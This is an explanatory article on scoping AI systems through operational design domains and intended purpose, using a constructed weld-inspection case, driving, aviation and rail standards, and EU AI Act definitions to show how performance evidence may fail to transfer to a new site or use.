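# Operational Design Domain and Intended Purpose: Scoping an AI System for a New Deployment Context

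## What is fixed when an AI system is scoped, and what counts as a new context?

The operational design domain (ODD) of an AI system is the set of conditions under which its makers designed it to work properly, such as light, weather, equipment and type of site. Its intended purpose is the use for which the provider offers it, including the context and conditions of that use. The first term comes from automated driving and the second from product law. Engineers, regulators and buyers now use both to scope AI systems, which means writing down what a system is for and where it works before anyone relies on it. This record matters most when someone wants to use the same system somewhere else, because only some of the evidence from the first site will hold at the new one.

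Suppose a camera at factory A photographs every weld on a production line, and a trained model flags the welds that look defective. One weld in ten is defective. The builders measured a sensitivity of 90% (the model flags 90 of every 100 defective welds) and a specificity of 90% (it passes 90 of every 100 good ones). The owner now wants to use the system at factory B, which makes 10,000 welds a day, 1% of them defective. If both rates hold there, the model will flag 90 of the day's 100 defective welds and 990 of the 9,900 good ones. The share of flagged welds that are defective will fall from half at A to one in twelve at B, even though the model is unchanged and is no worse at telling good welds from bad.

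That is the mild case, where only the defect rate differs. Scoping the system consists of four decisions, and the move to B can invalidate any of them without affecting the others.

| Decision | What it fixes | Factory A (constructed) | A possible change at factory B (constructed) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operational design domain | The operating conditions under which the system should work properly | Steady lamps, bare steel | Daylight from roof windows, coated steel |
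| Intended purpose | The use for which the provider offers the system, with its context and conditions | Show inspectors where to look first; they still examine every weld | Release unflagged welds without inspection |
| User interaction | Who works with the system, what they see, what they decide and what they can override | Weld inspectors who see the photograph and can overrule the flag | Line operators who see a red lamp and cannot overrule it |
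| Performance requirements | Measurable levels the system must reach, with the conditions and population of the measurement | At least 90% sensitivity on A's welds | At least 98%, because a broken weld could injure someone |

### How the four decisions depend on one another

The decisions in the table depend on one another, as a real case close to the constructed one shows. In the 2025 *Industrial and Trustworthy AI Challenge*, held by the French research programme Confiance AI, entrants had to sort photographs of welds on Renault car bodies into good, defective and unknown. Until then, a human operator had consistently inspected the welds for legal reasons related to user safety, and Renault wanted to reduce the number of inspections.

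That purpose determines which errors matter. A defective weld that the model passes may go into a car, whereas if the model outputs "unknown", the operator looks at one more photograph. The organisers therefore penalised some errors more than others, and penalised a missed defect more heavily on some seams than on others. Plain accuracy would have been a useless measure because only 500 of the 22,851 images show a defect, so a model that labelled every weld good would be right 97.8% of the time without finding any defects.

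The consequences of an error then depend on how users interact with the system. An output of "unknown" does little harm only when an operator has the time and authority to deal with it. Without that operator, either the line stops or a weld goes unchecked.

The domain specifies the conditions under which a performance figure was measured. Confiance AI set a range for brightness and allowed the seam to be rotated by up to 10 degrees either way and the part to be up to 5 millimetres out of place. A score on such images does not show how the system would perform on a photograph with the seam rotated by 25 degrees. Heyn, Subbiah and colleagues (2022), in *Setting AI in context*, state the general rule for automated driving: a use case assumes a context, and the requirements that engineers derive from the use case hold only in that context.

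There seems to be no agreed order for making these decisions. Heyn and colleagues interviewed 13 people, most of them at car makers and their suppliers. One described starting from the use case, finding the context in which it actually occurs, and deriving the ODD from that. Another started with a provisional ODD, derived use cases from it, and adjusted the two "back and forth" until they fitted, widening the domain as the team learned what the system could do. Thirteen interviews are too few to show how common either practice is. The interviewees also said that people do not always communicate their assumptions about the context as assumptions, which may matter more for reuse. A team reusing a system at factory B will not think to check the lighting if nobody at factory A wrote down that the lamps are always on.

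### Where the two terms come from

SAE International, an engineering association, first issued its J3016 vocabulary for driving automation in January 2014. That edition used "driving mode" to mean a type of driving, such as expressway merging or a slow traffic jam. In SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2016), "operational design domain" replaced many uses of that term. SAE International's *J3016* (2021) defines it as the operating conditions under which a system or feature "is specifically designed to function". These include limits on environment, place and time of day, and any traffic or road features that must be present or absent. For example, a vehicle might be designed to drive only inside a military base, in daylight, at no more than 25 miles per hour. SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving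 Automation Systems* (2026), published in September 2026, reworded the short descriptions of the levels of driving automation, which run from Level 0 to Level 5.

The ODD doesn't cover what the human does. SAE International uses a separate term, "usage specification", for a particular level of automation within a particular ODD. On a stretch of freeway, a Level 2 feature steers and controls speed while the driver supervises, whereas a Level 3 feature does the driving and the person behind the wheel must be ready to respond to an alert. These are two features with two usage specifications, even if the road and weather are identical. The human's role is the one the designers expect, so a driver who stops watching the road while adaptive cruise control is on still has the role of driver under J3016. A written description of the user's interaction with the system is therefore an assumption about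 how people will behave, and it can be false from the first day of use.

By 2026 the ODD had become part of regulation. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reported that a United Nations forum adopted the first global rules for fully autonomous driving systems in June. The earlier draft, summarised by the law firm Sidley in *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), required manufacturers to describe the ODD, including its geographic limits, roads, weather, light and other road users.

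The term "intended purpose" comes from European medical device law, where it means the use that a manufacturer states on the label, in the instructions and in its advertising. The EU's AI Act has adopted the term for AI systems. A system's intended purpose therefore depends largely on how the provider describes it. The same phone app can be a photo album or a medical device, depending on whether its maker offers it for storing pictures of moles or for assessing them. Because the purpose can change without any change to the code, engineers may not notice.

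### The designed domain and the real site

An ODD describes the conditions a system is designed for. Automated-driving engineers call the conditions at the deployment site the target operational domain. FAME's *Target operational domain (TOD)* (2024), an entry in an EU-funded glossary that follows the standard ISO 34503, defines it as the conditions in which an automated driving system will be expected to operate, and adds that some may lie outside the ODD.

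ISO's *Road Vehicles* (2022), a draft of that standard, goes further, stating that in all practical cases an ODD will fail to cover everything that can occur at the site. It concludes that the boundary has to be objective and that the vehicle needs a fallback for when conditions cross it. It also names a current operational domain, the conditions the vehicle is meeting now, which the vehicle must keep comparing with the ODD.

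In the constructed example, the target operational domain is factory B as it actually is, including the August sun on the line at four in the afternoon and the camera that someone knocked last week. A manager who copies the ODD from factory A's documents and changes only the factory name learns nothing about the conditions at B.

Copying a limit from another document is also risky. In *Building Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, a paper from the train maker Alstom, Lefebvre Renard, Lébé and colleagues (2026) argue that every AI application would benefit from the driving industry's ODD methods, and they use the Renault welds as their example. They give the permitted rotation as 30 degrees either way, where Confiance AI gives 10. Perhaps the range changed between versions or someone miscopied it. An engineer who took the limit from the paper would let the model judge photographs that the competition's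 rules send to the operator.

### What counts as a new context

Factories A and B belong to the same class of use cases, meaning applications that share a task and a type of input but differ in site, equipment, population or users. In both factories, the model assesses welds from photographs. This similarity makes reuse attractive, but it guarantees only that the task is the same, and how well the model performs that task depends on the site.

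Moving a system to a new site for the same task does not change its purpose. The definition of a defect, the test procedure and the relative severity of each error can usually carry over. The remaining work is to compare conditions at the two sites and measure performance again.

Giving the same model a new role is a different kind of change, and it can happen at the same site. Suppose factory A stops inspecting the welds that the model does not flag. The images stay the same, and the model's measured sensitivity is still 90%. But an inspector used to catch the defects the model missed, and now nobody does, so 90% may be far too low for the new role. Similarly, the Level 2 and Level 3 features have different roles on the same freeway.

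A new task invalidates more of the earlier work. Suppose the owner wants the system to predict how many years each weld will last. The labels from factory A record whether a weld was defective on the day it was photographed, but not when it failed, so the old test set cannot be used to score the predictions. The camera, the mounting and some of the image processing may still be useful, but the earlier performance evidence does not apply to the new task.

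Real projects can combine a new site with a new role. The owner may want to install the system at factory B and drop the manual inspection at the same time. It is better to settle the new role first, since what needs to be measured at the new site depends on the system's purpose.

Even a change of site alone can invalidate a measurement of a model's performance. The cause is usually called distribution shift, a difference between the data developers used to build and test the model and the data it receives in use. Here x is the photograph and y is the true state of the weld. Three things can change.

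- The inputs, P(x). Factory B's camera gives darker photographs, or coated steel throws reflections that bare steel did not.
- The frequency of outcomes, P(y). Defects fall from 10% to 1%. If bad welds at B still look as bad welds looked at A, and good welds as good ones did, then sensitivity and specificity survive and only the make-up of the flagged pile changes. The one-in-twelve figure rests on that assumption.
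- The relation between the two. Factory B's customer rejects a half-millimetre pore that A's customer accepted, so the same photograph now deserves a different verdict.

The categories overlap. Fewer defects also mean fewer photographs of defects, so a change in P(y) also shifts P(x). The categories still matter because they call for different checks. Lefebvre Renard and colleagues define data drift as a significant change in the data distribution compared with the training data, and consider it feasible to detect. A detector that checks only the photographs will probably detect the change to a darker camera, but it will miss the change to a stricter customer, because the photographs at B look like the old ones and only the right answers have changed.

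### Why learned systems are harder to scope

If factory A had used conventional software whose one rule was to reject any seam narrower than 4 millimetres, an engineer at B could read the rule, ask whether 4 millimetres suits B's parts, and check that the camera measures correctly. The rule might still fail at B, as conventional programs can when someone moves them, but anyone who read the rule could see the assumption.

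A trained model contains no such line. Berghoff, Böddinghaus and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Auditable AI Systems*, a white paper from a workshop of Germany's information security office, the TÜV testing association and the research institute Fraunhofer HHI, give three reasons why these systems are harder to audit than classical software. There are far too many possible inputs to test exhaustively. The behaviour depends strongly on the training data, so inconsistencies in the data can have serious consequences. The inner structure of most such models is also hard for people to interpret. On this last point, Lefebvre Renard and colleagues (2026) warn that explanations computed after training only represent a model's reasoning, and may do so badly. They consider it safest for now to use a model simple enough to read.

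The limits in an ODD have to come from outside the model. ISO gives the example of a driving system that can handle only light rain, below 2.5 millimetres an hour, and requires its ODD to state the limit in that detail. Engineers can't read such a figure from a neural network, so they have to find it by testing. If they tested only in drizzle, they know that the system works in drizzle but not how much heavier the rain can get before it fails.

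The domain also determines which examples a model learns from. Heyn and colleagues point out that developers cannot find the right data for training and validation without a clearly outlined context. A team therefore has to describe a learned system's domain early, whereas it can describe the limits of a conventional program after finishing it. Widening the domain later may require new training examples as well as a revised description.

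Mathematical guarantees exist, but each applies only near a single input. For a model f and a photograph x, a robustness certificate is a number c such that f(x + δ) = f(x) for every alteration δ smaller than c. The certificate can hold even if the model has classified x wrongly. Lefebvre Renard and colleagues distinguish this stability from generalisation, the ability to perform well on data that the model has not seen, which is what factory B needs.

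Written limits on the inputs have a similar gap. In driving, an ODD lists conditions in the world, such as rain or road type. Confiance AI defines the ODD for the welds as a set of input images, with ranges for brightness, rotation and position. It notes that blur can vary but sets no limit on it. In a photograph of coated steel from the hypothetical factory B, the brightness, a seam 4 degrees off and a part 2 millimetres out of place are all within range. But the coating also leaves a pale streak along the seam that no training image contained. The model, which has no instruction to answer "unknown", classifies the weld as good, and the operator never sees the photograph.

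## How is an operational design domain described and compared with a new site?

An ODD is usually a list of attributes, each with the values that the system can handle. Confiance AI's weld domain sets limits on brightness, rotation and position. A road vehicle needs many more attributes, and standards bodies have tried to agree on which ones to include so that people can compare domains from different companies.

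### Attribute lists and ontologies

ISO 34503 uses the taxonomy of driving conditions that the British specification BSI PAS 1883 set out in 2020. The standard sets requirements for a hierarchy of attributes and for the format in which developers define a domain (ISO, 2023). Scenery, for example, is divided into zones, drivable area and other elements. The standard applies mainly to Level 3 and Level 4 driving systems, because a Level 5 vehicle could drive anywhere and would have no limits to list. Railways have had their own specification, DIN DKE SPEC 99004, since May 2025.

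ASAM's *OpenODD*, a concept paper from an association of car makers, suppliers and tool vendors, proposes a machine-readable format with measurable limits, so that a simulator can decide whether a test drive falls inside the domain. The paper distinguishes domains from scenarios. A divided single-lane road with a T-junction and passenger cars is part of a domain, and it becomes a scenario once somebody specifies what the cars do. Two of the functions ASAM wants matter for reuse: finding which scenarios a new version of a domain adds or removes, and estimating how often a scenario occurs so that its test result gets the right weight in the overall assessment.

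ASAM also explains that a domain can be complete, even though its list of attributes never is, in the sense that its author can specify which values of every listed attribute are inside and which are outside. By default, a permissive domain includes anything the author doesn't mention, and a restrictive domain excludes it. In the constructed example, if factory A's domain didn't specify the type of metal, a permissive rule would include aluminium welds, even though the model has never been trained or tested on one.

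A list of separate ranges also allows every combination of the values in them. An ontology, a formal description of the things in a domain and how they relate, can rule some combinations out. *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* (Christensen, Köster and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a car's smallest possible turning radius, which depends on its speed. At factory A, the model might cope with a seam rotated by 10 degrees or with the dimmest permitted light, but fail when both occur in one photograph.

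Developers then need to know whether their data cover the domain they have described. Rabe, in *Bidirectional Traceability between Datasets and ODDs*, proposes a five-step check. A team describes the domain in ordinary language, identifies its dimensions (weather, road type, other vehicles), turns these into a formal set of scenarios, and looks up which scenarios the existing data contain. Finally, it drops surplus data and collects what is missing. Three properties summarise the result: whether every scenario has data, whether each has enough, and whether the proportions match the domain. The idea is sensible and would be easy to apply to welds, but it is a doctoral proposal, and Rabe lists trials on established driving datasets among the next steps.

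### What engineers find difficult

Interviews by Heyn and colleagues show that practice was far from these schemes. The researchers grouped the interviewees' complaints into themes and kept those that most of a focus group endorsed. The focus group was made up of four of the 13 interviewees, so its agreement is weak confirmation.

Some of the trouble came from vague terms such as "good weather conditions", which made descriptions hard to compare. Car makers, and even teams within one company, also wrote ODDs in different ways. All the interviewees wanted a standard. The study came out before ISO 34503, so part of that complaint may be out of date. Interviewees also said there was no accepted way to argue that an ODD was complete, and a standard format does less to solve that problem.

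Some problems were organisational. The developers who wrote a function often had no part in defining its context, and often had no way to report back when they discovered during development that the context had changed. Teams that did not know the real context also set overly strict limits at first, which can lengthen testing and affects reuse. If factory A's engineers set strict limits out of caution, a condition at factory B can fall outside the ODD even though the model would handle it well.

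Interviewees hoped to learn from confined sites such as harbours and factory grounds before moving to wider ones. They also suggested a tool that would propose an ODD from the context, the requirements and the test cases. Most thought SAE International's definition in J3016 was incomplete. They wanted the ODD to include the state of the vehicle's own sensors, as well as the driver's behaviour, which the standard handles separately. Aviation engineers have already started including sensor state in the ODD.

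### Dividing a domain among the layers of a system

*Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products* (Kaakai, Adibhatla and colleagues, 2023) starts from the operating conditions of the whole aircraft and assigns parts of them to its subsystems, with a separate ODD for each layer. The parameters include the environment, the aircraft's operation (altitude, pitch, speed) and its health, for instance whether the function must still work after a sensor fails.

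Their worked example is a learned function for take-off. The aircraft's flight envelope gives the permitted combinations of altitude and speed. The designers assign part of this envelope to the component that contains the model: speeds up to Mach 0.4 and altitudes from 1,300 feet below sea level to 15,000 feet above it. Too few take-offs below sea level have been recorded to train the model on them, so its own domain starts at sea level. The component must still handle airports below sea level, perhaps by switching to a conventional function.

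This separation is useful when a system moves to a new site. At factory B, aluminium welds may be outside the model's domain but still within the inspection system's domain, if another part of the system handles them.

Kaakai and colleagues then classify the data that such a component may receive in service. An outlier lies outside the written limits, but sometimes the limits are wrong. For example, heavy cargo aircraft can exceed a limit of Mach 0.4 during take-off, so either the designers meant to exclude them or someone forgot a requirement. An "inlier" is a bad value that looks acceptable, such as an altitude reading of 2,000 feet when the true altitude is 20,000 feet, caused by a scaling error.

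The most troublesome category is "novelty", where every listed parameter is within range but the case should have been outside the domain, because the list lacks a parameter. In the example, a domain defined only by altitude and speed does not include air temperature, so at 14,000 feet and Mach 0.3 the model can give a response that suits Mach 0.225. The pale streak on factory B's coated steel is also a case of novelty, since brightness, rotation and position were all within range.

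A range check can't detect novelty while the system is running, because engineers who knew how to detect it would have made it a parameter. Occasionally an out-of-range output reveals the problem. Otherwise, engineers have to search harder for relevant parameters during design and revise the list when tests or service records reveal a new one. The flight envelope is only an illustration. The scheme has the support of an industry committee and of practitioners who are trying it on applications such as collision avoidance, but Kaakai and colleagues do not measure whether it prevents errors.

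### Deriving a domain from recorded data

If experts cannot list the relations between parameters, it may be possible to derive them from records of operating conditions. Christensen and colleagues at the German Aerospace Center build a domain directly from such records. Each record is a point x, with one coordinate for each measured condition.

The engineers first label records as inside or outside the domain and set some of the inside ones apart for later use. They merge inside records that the instruments cannot tell apart, so that logging one condition a thousand times does not distort the shape of the domain. Each remaining inside record becomes an anchor. Around anchor xᵢ the method places a smooth bump called the local affinity:

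αᵢ(x) = exp(−½ · Σₖ (xₖ − xᵢₖ)² / vᵢₖ)

Here k runs over the measured conditions, and vᵢₖ is the square of the bump's width along axis k. The affinity is 1 at the anchor and falls towards 0 with distance, reaching about 0.61 at one width away along a single axis.

The method combines the bumps into a global affinity:

α(x) = 1 − (1 − α₁(x)) · (1 − α₂(x)) · … · (1 − α_N(x))

A point one width from each of two anchors scores about 0.85, which is higher than its score from either anchor alone. The score is always between 0 and 1.

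The spacing of the data determines the width of each bump. Bumps around closely spaced anchors are wide enough to bridge the gaps, while an isolated anchor gets a narrow bump that adds little to the domain. With 1,000 anchors, the widest bump is about 2.6 times the median distance between neighbours. The method first puts every parameter on a common scale, and the widths scale with that median distance, so switching from feet to metres does not change the domain.

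The algorithm then turns to the records that the engineers labelled as outside, each of which must score no more than a small limit ξ. It finds the record with the highest score, narrows the bump that contributes most to that score, and repeats this until all of these records are within the limit. Because this controls the score only at the recorded points, a dangerous region with no records in it may remain inside.

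Finally, the method needs a membership threshold ζ, so that x counts as inside when α(x) ≥ ζ. The engineers choose what share of genuine inside records they will accept excluding by mistake, say 10%. They score the records they set apart and, if there are 999, take the 100th lowest score as the threshold. A new inside record then has at most a 10% chance of being wrongly excluded, provided it comes from the same source as the 999.

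#### The aviation test

Christensen and colleagues tried the method on two components of ACAS X, a collision avoidance system under development. One component handles vertical separation and the other horizontal. Earlier work had defined the domain of each, so the team could compare the derived domains with known ones. They used 622,110 anchors for the vertical component and 385,925 for the horizontal one, and tested each derived domain on a million points. Half of these points came from a range slightly wider than the known one, and half from small displacements of the anchors.

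At every threshold, more than 99% of the points that the method placed inside the domain were inside it. But at the threshold for 10% wrongful exclusion, it recovered only 59% of the test points in the vertical domain and 46% of those in the horizontal one. The recorded flights had never entered large parts of either domain.

The kernel method did well at excluding holes within the domain. The team cut out a region where two aircraft are within 300 feet vertically and at most 8 seconds from their closest approach. A convex hull, the tightest shape without dents or holes that contains all the anchors, wrongly included 55% of held-out points from that region. The kernel method wrongly included 4.2%, and 0.55% when it also used outside records.

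In tests with 1,000 anchors, an older statistical method, the ordinary Gaussian mixture model, ranked points somewhat better than the method of Christensen and colleagues on all five artificial domains. They do not claim that their method estimates densities better. They favor it for properties that an auditor would want, mainly that the same records give the same domain regardless of the order in which they arrive. The method needs its calibration step because its results in five dimensions depend heavily on the threshold. At a fixed threshold of 0.5, it let in 86% of the points that should have been outside.

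A domain of this kind covers the conditions where records are dense, whether or not the system is safe in them. If factory A's line often ran with a dirty lens, the domain includes running with a dirty lens. Christensen and colleagues state this limit and say they have not evaluated the method under distribution shift or with mislabelled records.

To compare factory B with A, one could score B's records against A's domain and count how many fall below the threshold. That count needs a baseline, because with a 10% budget, up to about 10% of A's own records would fall outside the domain too. A result of 12% at B would therefore be weak evidence of anything new. The affinity can also be monitored live to check whether a running system is still in its domain.

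#### When two domains count as similar

The same work formally defines two domains as similar if they generate the same set of outputs, ignoring input regions of zero volume. The word is misleading for anyone who wants to compare sites, because two domains can be similar even if they have different numbers of inputs. In the example, one domain consists of pairs of non-negative numbers whose sum is at most 2, and its output is the sum. The other consists of single numbers from 0 to 2, and its output is the number itself. Both produce every value from 0 to 2, so they are similar.

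If the verdict on each weld is taken as the output, factories A and B are similar domains under this definition because both yield "good" and "defective", even if every weld at B is aluminium. As it stands, the definition cannot measure how far a new site differs from an old one. Christensen and colleagues acknowledge that it ignores the meaning, frequency and seriousness of outputs, and they leave refinements to future work.

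### Domains as probability distributions

The technical report *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (Wiesbrock, September 2026) focuses on how often different inputs occur. Its opening example is a classifier that recognises 95% of cats and 85% of dogs. One tester uses 900 cats and 100 dogs and measures an accuracy of 94%. Another uses 100 cats and 900 dogs and measures 86%. Germany has about four cats for every three dogs, and with that mix the accuracy is 90.7%. Both testers worked correctly, but neither test set matched the mix of cats and dogs where the customer would use the classifier.

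Wiesbrock proposes attaching probabilities to an ontology that divides all possible situations into classes, such as "dog, black". Each class gets its probability of occurring at the site. If three in seven animals are dogs and a third of dogs are black, black dogs have a probability of 1/7. Ideally, the team subdivides the classes until the system is equally likely to fail on every case within a class. Wiesbrock admits that this is hardly achievable in practice and recommends making the classes as fine as possible.

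A railway has too many combinations of attributes for anyone to write down the probability of each. The modeller enters only the frequency of each attribute by itself, such as how often it snows and how often it is hot, and then adds the dependencies between attributes. Some are logical, such as the zero probability of snow at warm or hot temperatures. Others follow a curve, as temperature does over the day. An algorithm then searches for a joint distribution that reproduces the separate frequencies and stays as close as possible to the stated dependencies. The modeller can add noise to loosen the fit.

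Testers can draw new cases from this distribution. For a failure rate near 1%, Wiesbrock's formula asks for about 9,600 random cases to estimate the rate to within 0.2 percentage points at 95% confidence. Testers can also reuse old results by weighting each class according to its frequency at the site:

expected accuracy = Σ (frequency of class c at the site) × (accuracy on class c)

The weights change the statistical uncertainty, so the testers have to recalculate that as well. The sum works only if the old tests include every class that occurs more than rarely at the site. If factory A tested no aluminium, there is no measured accuracy to use in the aluminium term.

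Wiesbrock demonstrates the modelling on automatic train operation, including weather, track and signals. As evidence that it improves testing, Wiesbrock cites earlier experiments on a simple example, in which even rough statistical models did significantly better than choosing test cases by combination alone. These results are encouraging, but they don't show that the method works on a real train. In the snow example, Wiesbrock also assumes that temperature and precipitation are independent apart from the one stated rule. The answer will leave out any dependency that nobody entered, however elaborate the algorithm.

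### Calculating the gap at a new site

All these descriptions support the same basic comparison with a new site. The team lists the site's conditions, removes those the ODD already includes, and weights the rest by how often they occur.

The list of conditions has to come from the new site. Job sheets, maintenance logs and people who work the line are better starting points than A's attributes. Conditions that match no entry in the ODD should count as outside it until someone has tested them, which amounts to ASAM's restrictive rule.

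In the constructed example, suppose that 20% of the welds at B are aluminium and 15% are made under glare from the roof windows. A's ODD specifies steel and steady lamps, so both conditions are outside. The share of welds outside the ODD is

P(aluminium or glare) = P(aluminium) + P(glare) − P(both)

The two known percentages don't determine P(both). If metal and light are independent, 3% of welds have both properties (0.20 × 0.15) and 32% are outside the domain. If factory B welds aluminium only in the morning, when there is no glare, no welds have both properties and 35% are outside. If the aluminium station is right under the windows, so that every weld made under glare is aluminium, 20% are outside.

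| Welds at factory B (constructed) | No overlap | Independent | Greatest overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steel, no glare (inside the ODD) | 65% | 68% | 80% |
| Steel, glare | 15% | 12% | 0% |
| Aluminium, no glare | 20% | 17% | 5% |
| Aluminium, glare | 0% | 3% | 15% |
| Total outside the ODD | 35% | 32% | 20% |

At 10,000 welds a day, between 2,000 and 3,500 would be outside the ODD, depending on how much the two conditions overlap. The overlap also affects what the owner should do about these welds. Blinds on the roof windows would bring 1,500 welds a day back inside the ODD if there is no overlap, and 1,200 if the two conditions are independent. With the greatest overlap, the blinds would bring back none, because every weld they shade is aluminium and would still be outside the ODD.

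The test data also have to match the combinations. Photographs of aluminium in ordinary light would cover all of B's aluminium in the first case but only a quarter of it in the last.

Separate ranges for metal and light, however accurate, don't show what share of welds falls outside the operational design domain. Someone has to record both conditions on the same welds. This need not be expensive, because a random sample is enough. If 128 of 400 randomly chosen welds are outside the domain, the true share is probably between 27% and 37%. Glare varies with the season, so the sample should include welds from different times of year.

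Weighting by frequency can hide a failure in one group, as Wiesbrock illustrates with a detector for people on railway tracks. Suppose the detector is required to miss at most one person in 100 million, but it misses two in 100 million people with dark skin and almost nobody with light skin. If the two groups are equally common, the average meets the requirement even though the detector fails it for people with dark skin. Wiesbrock therefore demands the required level within each group. Similarly, at a new site, a condition that affects only half a percent of welds, out of a total gap of 32%, may deserve the first test if those welds hold a lifting hook.

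### Human categories and the model's own

The comparison so far has relied on categories that people find natural, such as glare, aluminium, fog and rain. In *Will the real Operating Domain please stand up?*, Ryan and McDermid object that a learned model does not work with these categories. It processes arrays of numbers, and what it handles well or badly may bear little relation to the categories people chose. Fog is hard for a human driver but may not be hard for a particular network. An image recognition model labelled street art on a building as a bus, and no ODD would have included an entry covering that mistake.

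Ryan and McDermid's second example is the fatal 2018 collision in Tempe, Arizona, between an automated test vehicle and a pedestrian pushing a bicycle. The vehicle kept changing its classification of her, lost track of her path each time, and failed to warn a distracted safety driver. They conclude that adding edge cases and tightening the written domain will "plug a few more holes" at best, and at worst create false confidence.

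Ryan and McDermid propose starting from the human domain, training the model, and then examining it to find out where it works. Engineers would use the gaps they discover to design safeguards, and would retrain only when a gap was dangerous and they had no better way to deal with it. This requires translating the model's internal representation into conditions that a safety engineer can recognise. The findings may also no longer hold after retraining, because the new model can have different gaps. Ryan and McDermid say they are unsure how feasible the approach is.

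The objection seems right as a warning about what an ODD can prove. The examples do not establish that a model has a stable domain of its own that engineers could discover. Its errors might be scattered so finely that no useful description exists. The gap calculation is still useful, because if 32% of B's welds differ from anything in the tests, that is a good reason to test them, whatever categories the model uses. But engineers cannot infer that the model will work on the other 68% because those welds are inside the ODD.

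Deriving the domain from data answers part of the objection. In Christensen and colleagues' method, the boundary follows the records and can have any shape, including holes that no expert would have thought of. But people still choose the variables, and if nobody logs air temperature or the reflectivity of the steel, the method cannot recover them. It also uses only the records and their labels, not the behavior of any particular model, so two models with different weaknesses would receive the same domain. The method may replace an expert's guess about the operating conditions, but it does not provide the interrogation that Ryan and McDermid have in mind.

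In *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) doubt that anyone can currently understand a learned component well enough to assure it. They instead propose putting simpler, conventionally engineered guards around it. A guard for a car might be forward radar that triggers emergency braking. But one crude guard for all conditions will brake too often, either because it detected a hazard late or because there was no hazard.

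Bloomfield and Rushby take up the idea of "micro-ODDs", small domains that each match one guard. Radar with emergency braking may suit dense traffic. On a highway, a better guard would use cameras and conventional image processing to look further ahead, and would reduce speed. A detector identifies which small domain the car is in and selects the guard. The detector also needs strong assurance, but its task is much simpler than driving, and Bloomfield and Rushby think it could conceivably work without AI.

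Micro-ODDs are still human categories, so they do not answer Ryan and McDermid directly, but they reduce how much depends on the answer. If the guard works throughout its small domain, it can catch a dangerous action even when nobody can explain why the model chose it. Bloomfield and Rushby present this as an architecture and report no trial of it. Its weak point is the detector, because a guard selected for the wrong situation may not help. On a city street, it may be hard to recognise the situation without the kind of learned perception the guards are meant to check.

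This is easier to try in a factory. At factory B, the job sheet already records the metal and a light sensor can measure glare, so the detector would not need training. For steel in ordinary light, the guard could be a gauge that rejects any seam narrower than 4 millimetres, though it would miss defects that don't change the width. For all other welds, the guard could be an inspector, who would examine about 3,200 a day if metal and light are independent.

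## When does a new use become a new intended purpose?

A system can operate inside its domain and still be used for something outside its purpose. In the constructed example, the model at factory A scores every weld, and an inspector looks more closely at any weld it flags. The log also records who made each weld. Suppose a manager sorts the log by name, calculates the share of each welder's welds that the model flagged, and uses the ranking to set bonuses. The steel, lamps, photographs and scores have not changed, so the system would still pass a check of its domain.

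### Why the same scores need new tests

The model flags 90% of defective welds and 10% of good ones. If a share d of someone's welds is defective, the share that the model flags is

0.9d + 0.1(1 − d) = 0.1 + 0.8d

A welder who never makes a defective weld will therefore still have a flag rate of 10%, and one with A's average defect rate will have a rate of 18%. An inspector can check these false alarms in little time, but in a ranking they count against the welder.

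The 90% specificity is also an average. Suppose factory A has two welding stations with steady lamps, one dimmer than the other but still within the permitted range. The model passes 95% of good welds from the brighter station and 85% from the dimmer one. If a welder at each station makes 10% defective welds, the model will flag 13.5% of the welds from the brighter station and 22.5% from the dimmer one. The welder at the brighter station could make twice as many defective welds and still rank higher, with a flag rate of 22%.

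Chance adds more error. If a welder makes 100 welds a week and the long-run flag rate is 18%, the weekly rate can easily fall between 11% and 25%. Even a perfect count of defects would not show who caused them. The parts may have arrived badly cut, or the foreman may give the hardest seams to the best welder.

The original tests measured how well the model finds welds that need a closer look, so none of this was a flaw in them. To rank welders fairly, the owner would need error rates for each station, enough welds per person, and some evidence about what causes defects.

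### How EU law identifies the purpose

Suppose factory A bought its system from a vendor, which makes the vendor the provider and the factory the deployer. *Article 3*, in the European Commission's online edition of the AI Act, defines intended purpose as the use the provider intends, including its specific context and conditions. The evidence for the intended purpose is the information the provider supplies in the instructions for use, promotional or sales materials and statements, and technical documentation.

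Reasonably foreseeable misuse is use that does not accord with the intended purpose but may result from reasonably foreseeable human behaviour or from interaction with other systems, including other AI systems. The manager's ranking is an example of the first kind. The second kind would occur if personnel software imported the weld log every night and added a quality score to each employee's file without anyone having decided that it should.

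The same article defines performance as a system's ability to achieve its intended purpose. Under this definition, the figures from factory A describe performance at finding welds to inspect. Nobody has measured the system's performance at ranking welders, even though the scores are identical.

Because the definition covers sales materials and statements as well as the manual, a provider cannot settle the purpose with one careful sentence. The most detailed official reading is the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published on 19 May. In it, the European Commission asks providers to describe the functions and envisaged use without ambiguity, and to state any limits on use clearly, concretely and coherently across all materials. An exclusion in the terms of service is not enough if the provider's examples or product positioning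 promote the excluded use. (The draft applies this with particular force to systems that providers offer for a broad range of uses.)

In the constructed example, the vendor's manual might forbid assessing staff while its brochure shows a table ranking welders. On the European Commission's reading, the brochure would count against the vendor, and ranking staff could be part of the intended purpose from the start. This would hold even if no customer had opened the table, because the Commission expects the provider to assess the intended use before placing the system on the market or putting it into service.

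The Commission treats several AI systems as one if their combined purpose or joint outputs materially influence a decision about an individual, so splitting the function between products would not help the vendor either. If the vendor sold a weld inspector and a separate AI module for staff appraisal that were configured to work together, the classification would depend on the combination.

The draft is not binding, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can give an authoritative interpretation of the Act. According to Secure Privacy, a company that sells compliance software, the Commission extended the consultation to 23 July and said it would adopt the final guidelines by the end of 2026. As of early December, it does not appear to have adopted them. Details of the guidelines may still change, but the definitions are in the Act.

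### When the new use is high-risk

A new purpose has the greatest legal effect when it makes a system "high-risk". Under the Act, this term covers certain safety components and regulated products, and systems intended for a use listed in Annex III. The employment uses in that list include monitoring and evaluating workers' performance and behaviour.

The ranking of welders clearly fits. In the draft, the European Commission counts quality of work as performance and considers either systematic monitoring or systematic evaluation sufficient. The evaluation need not affect pay or any other formal term of employment, so the ranking would still fit without the bonuses.

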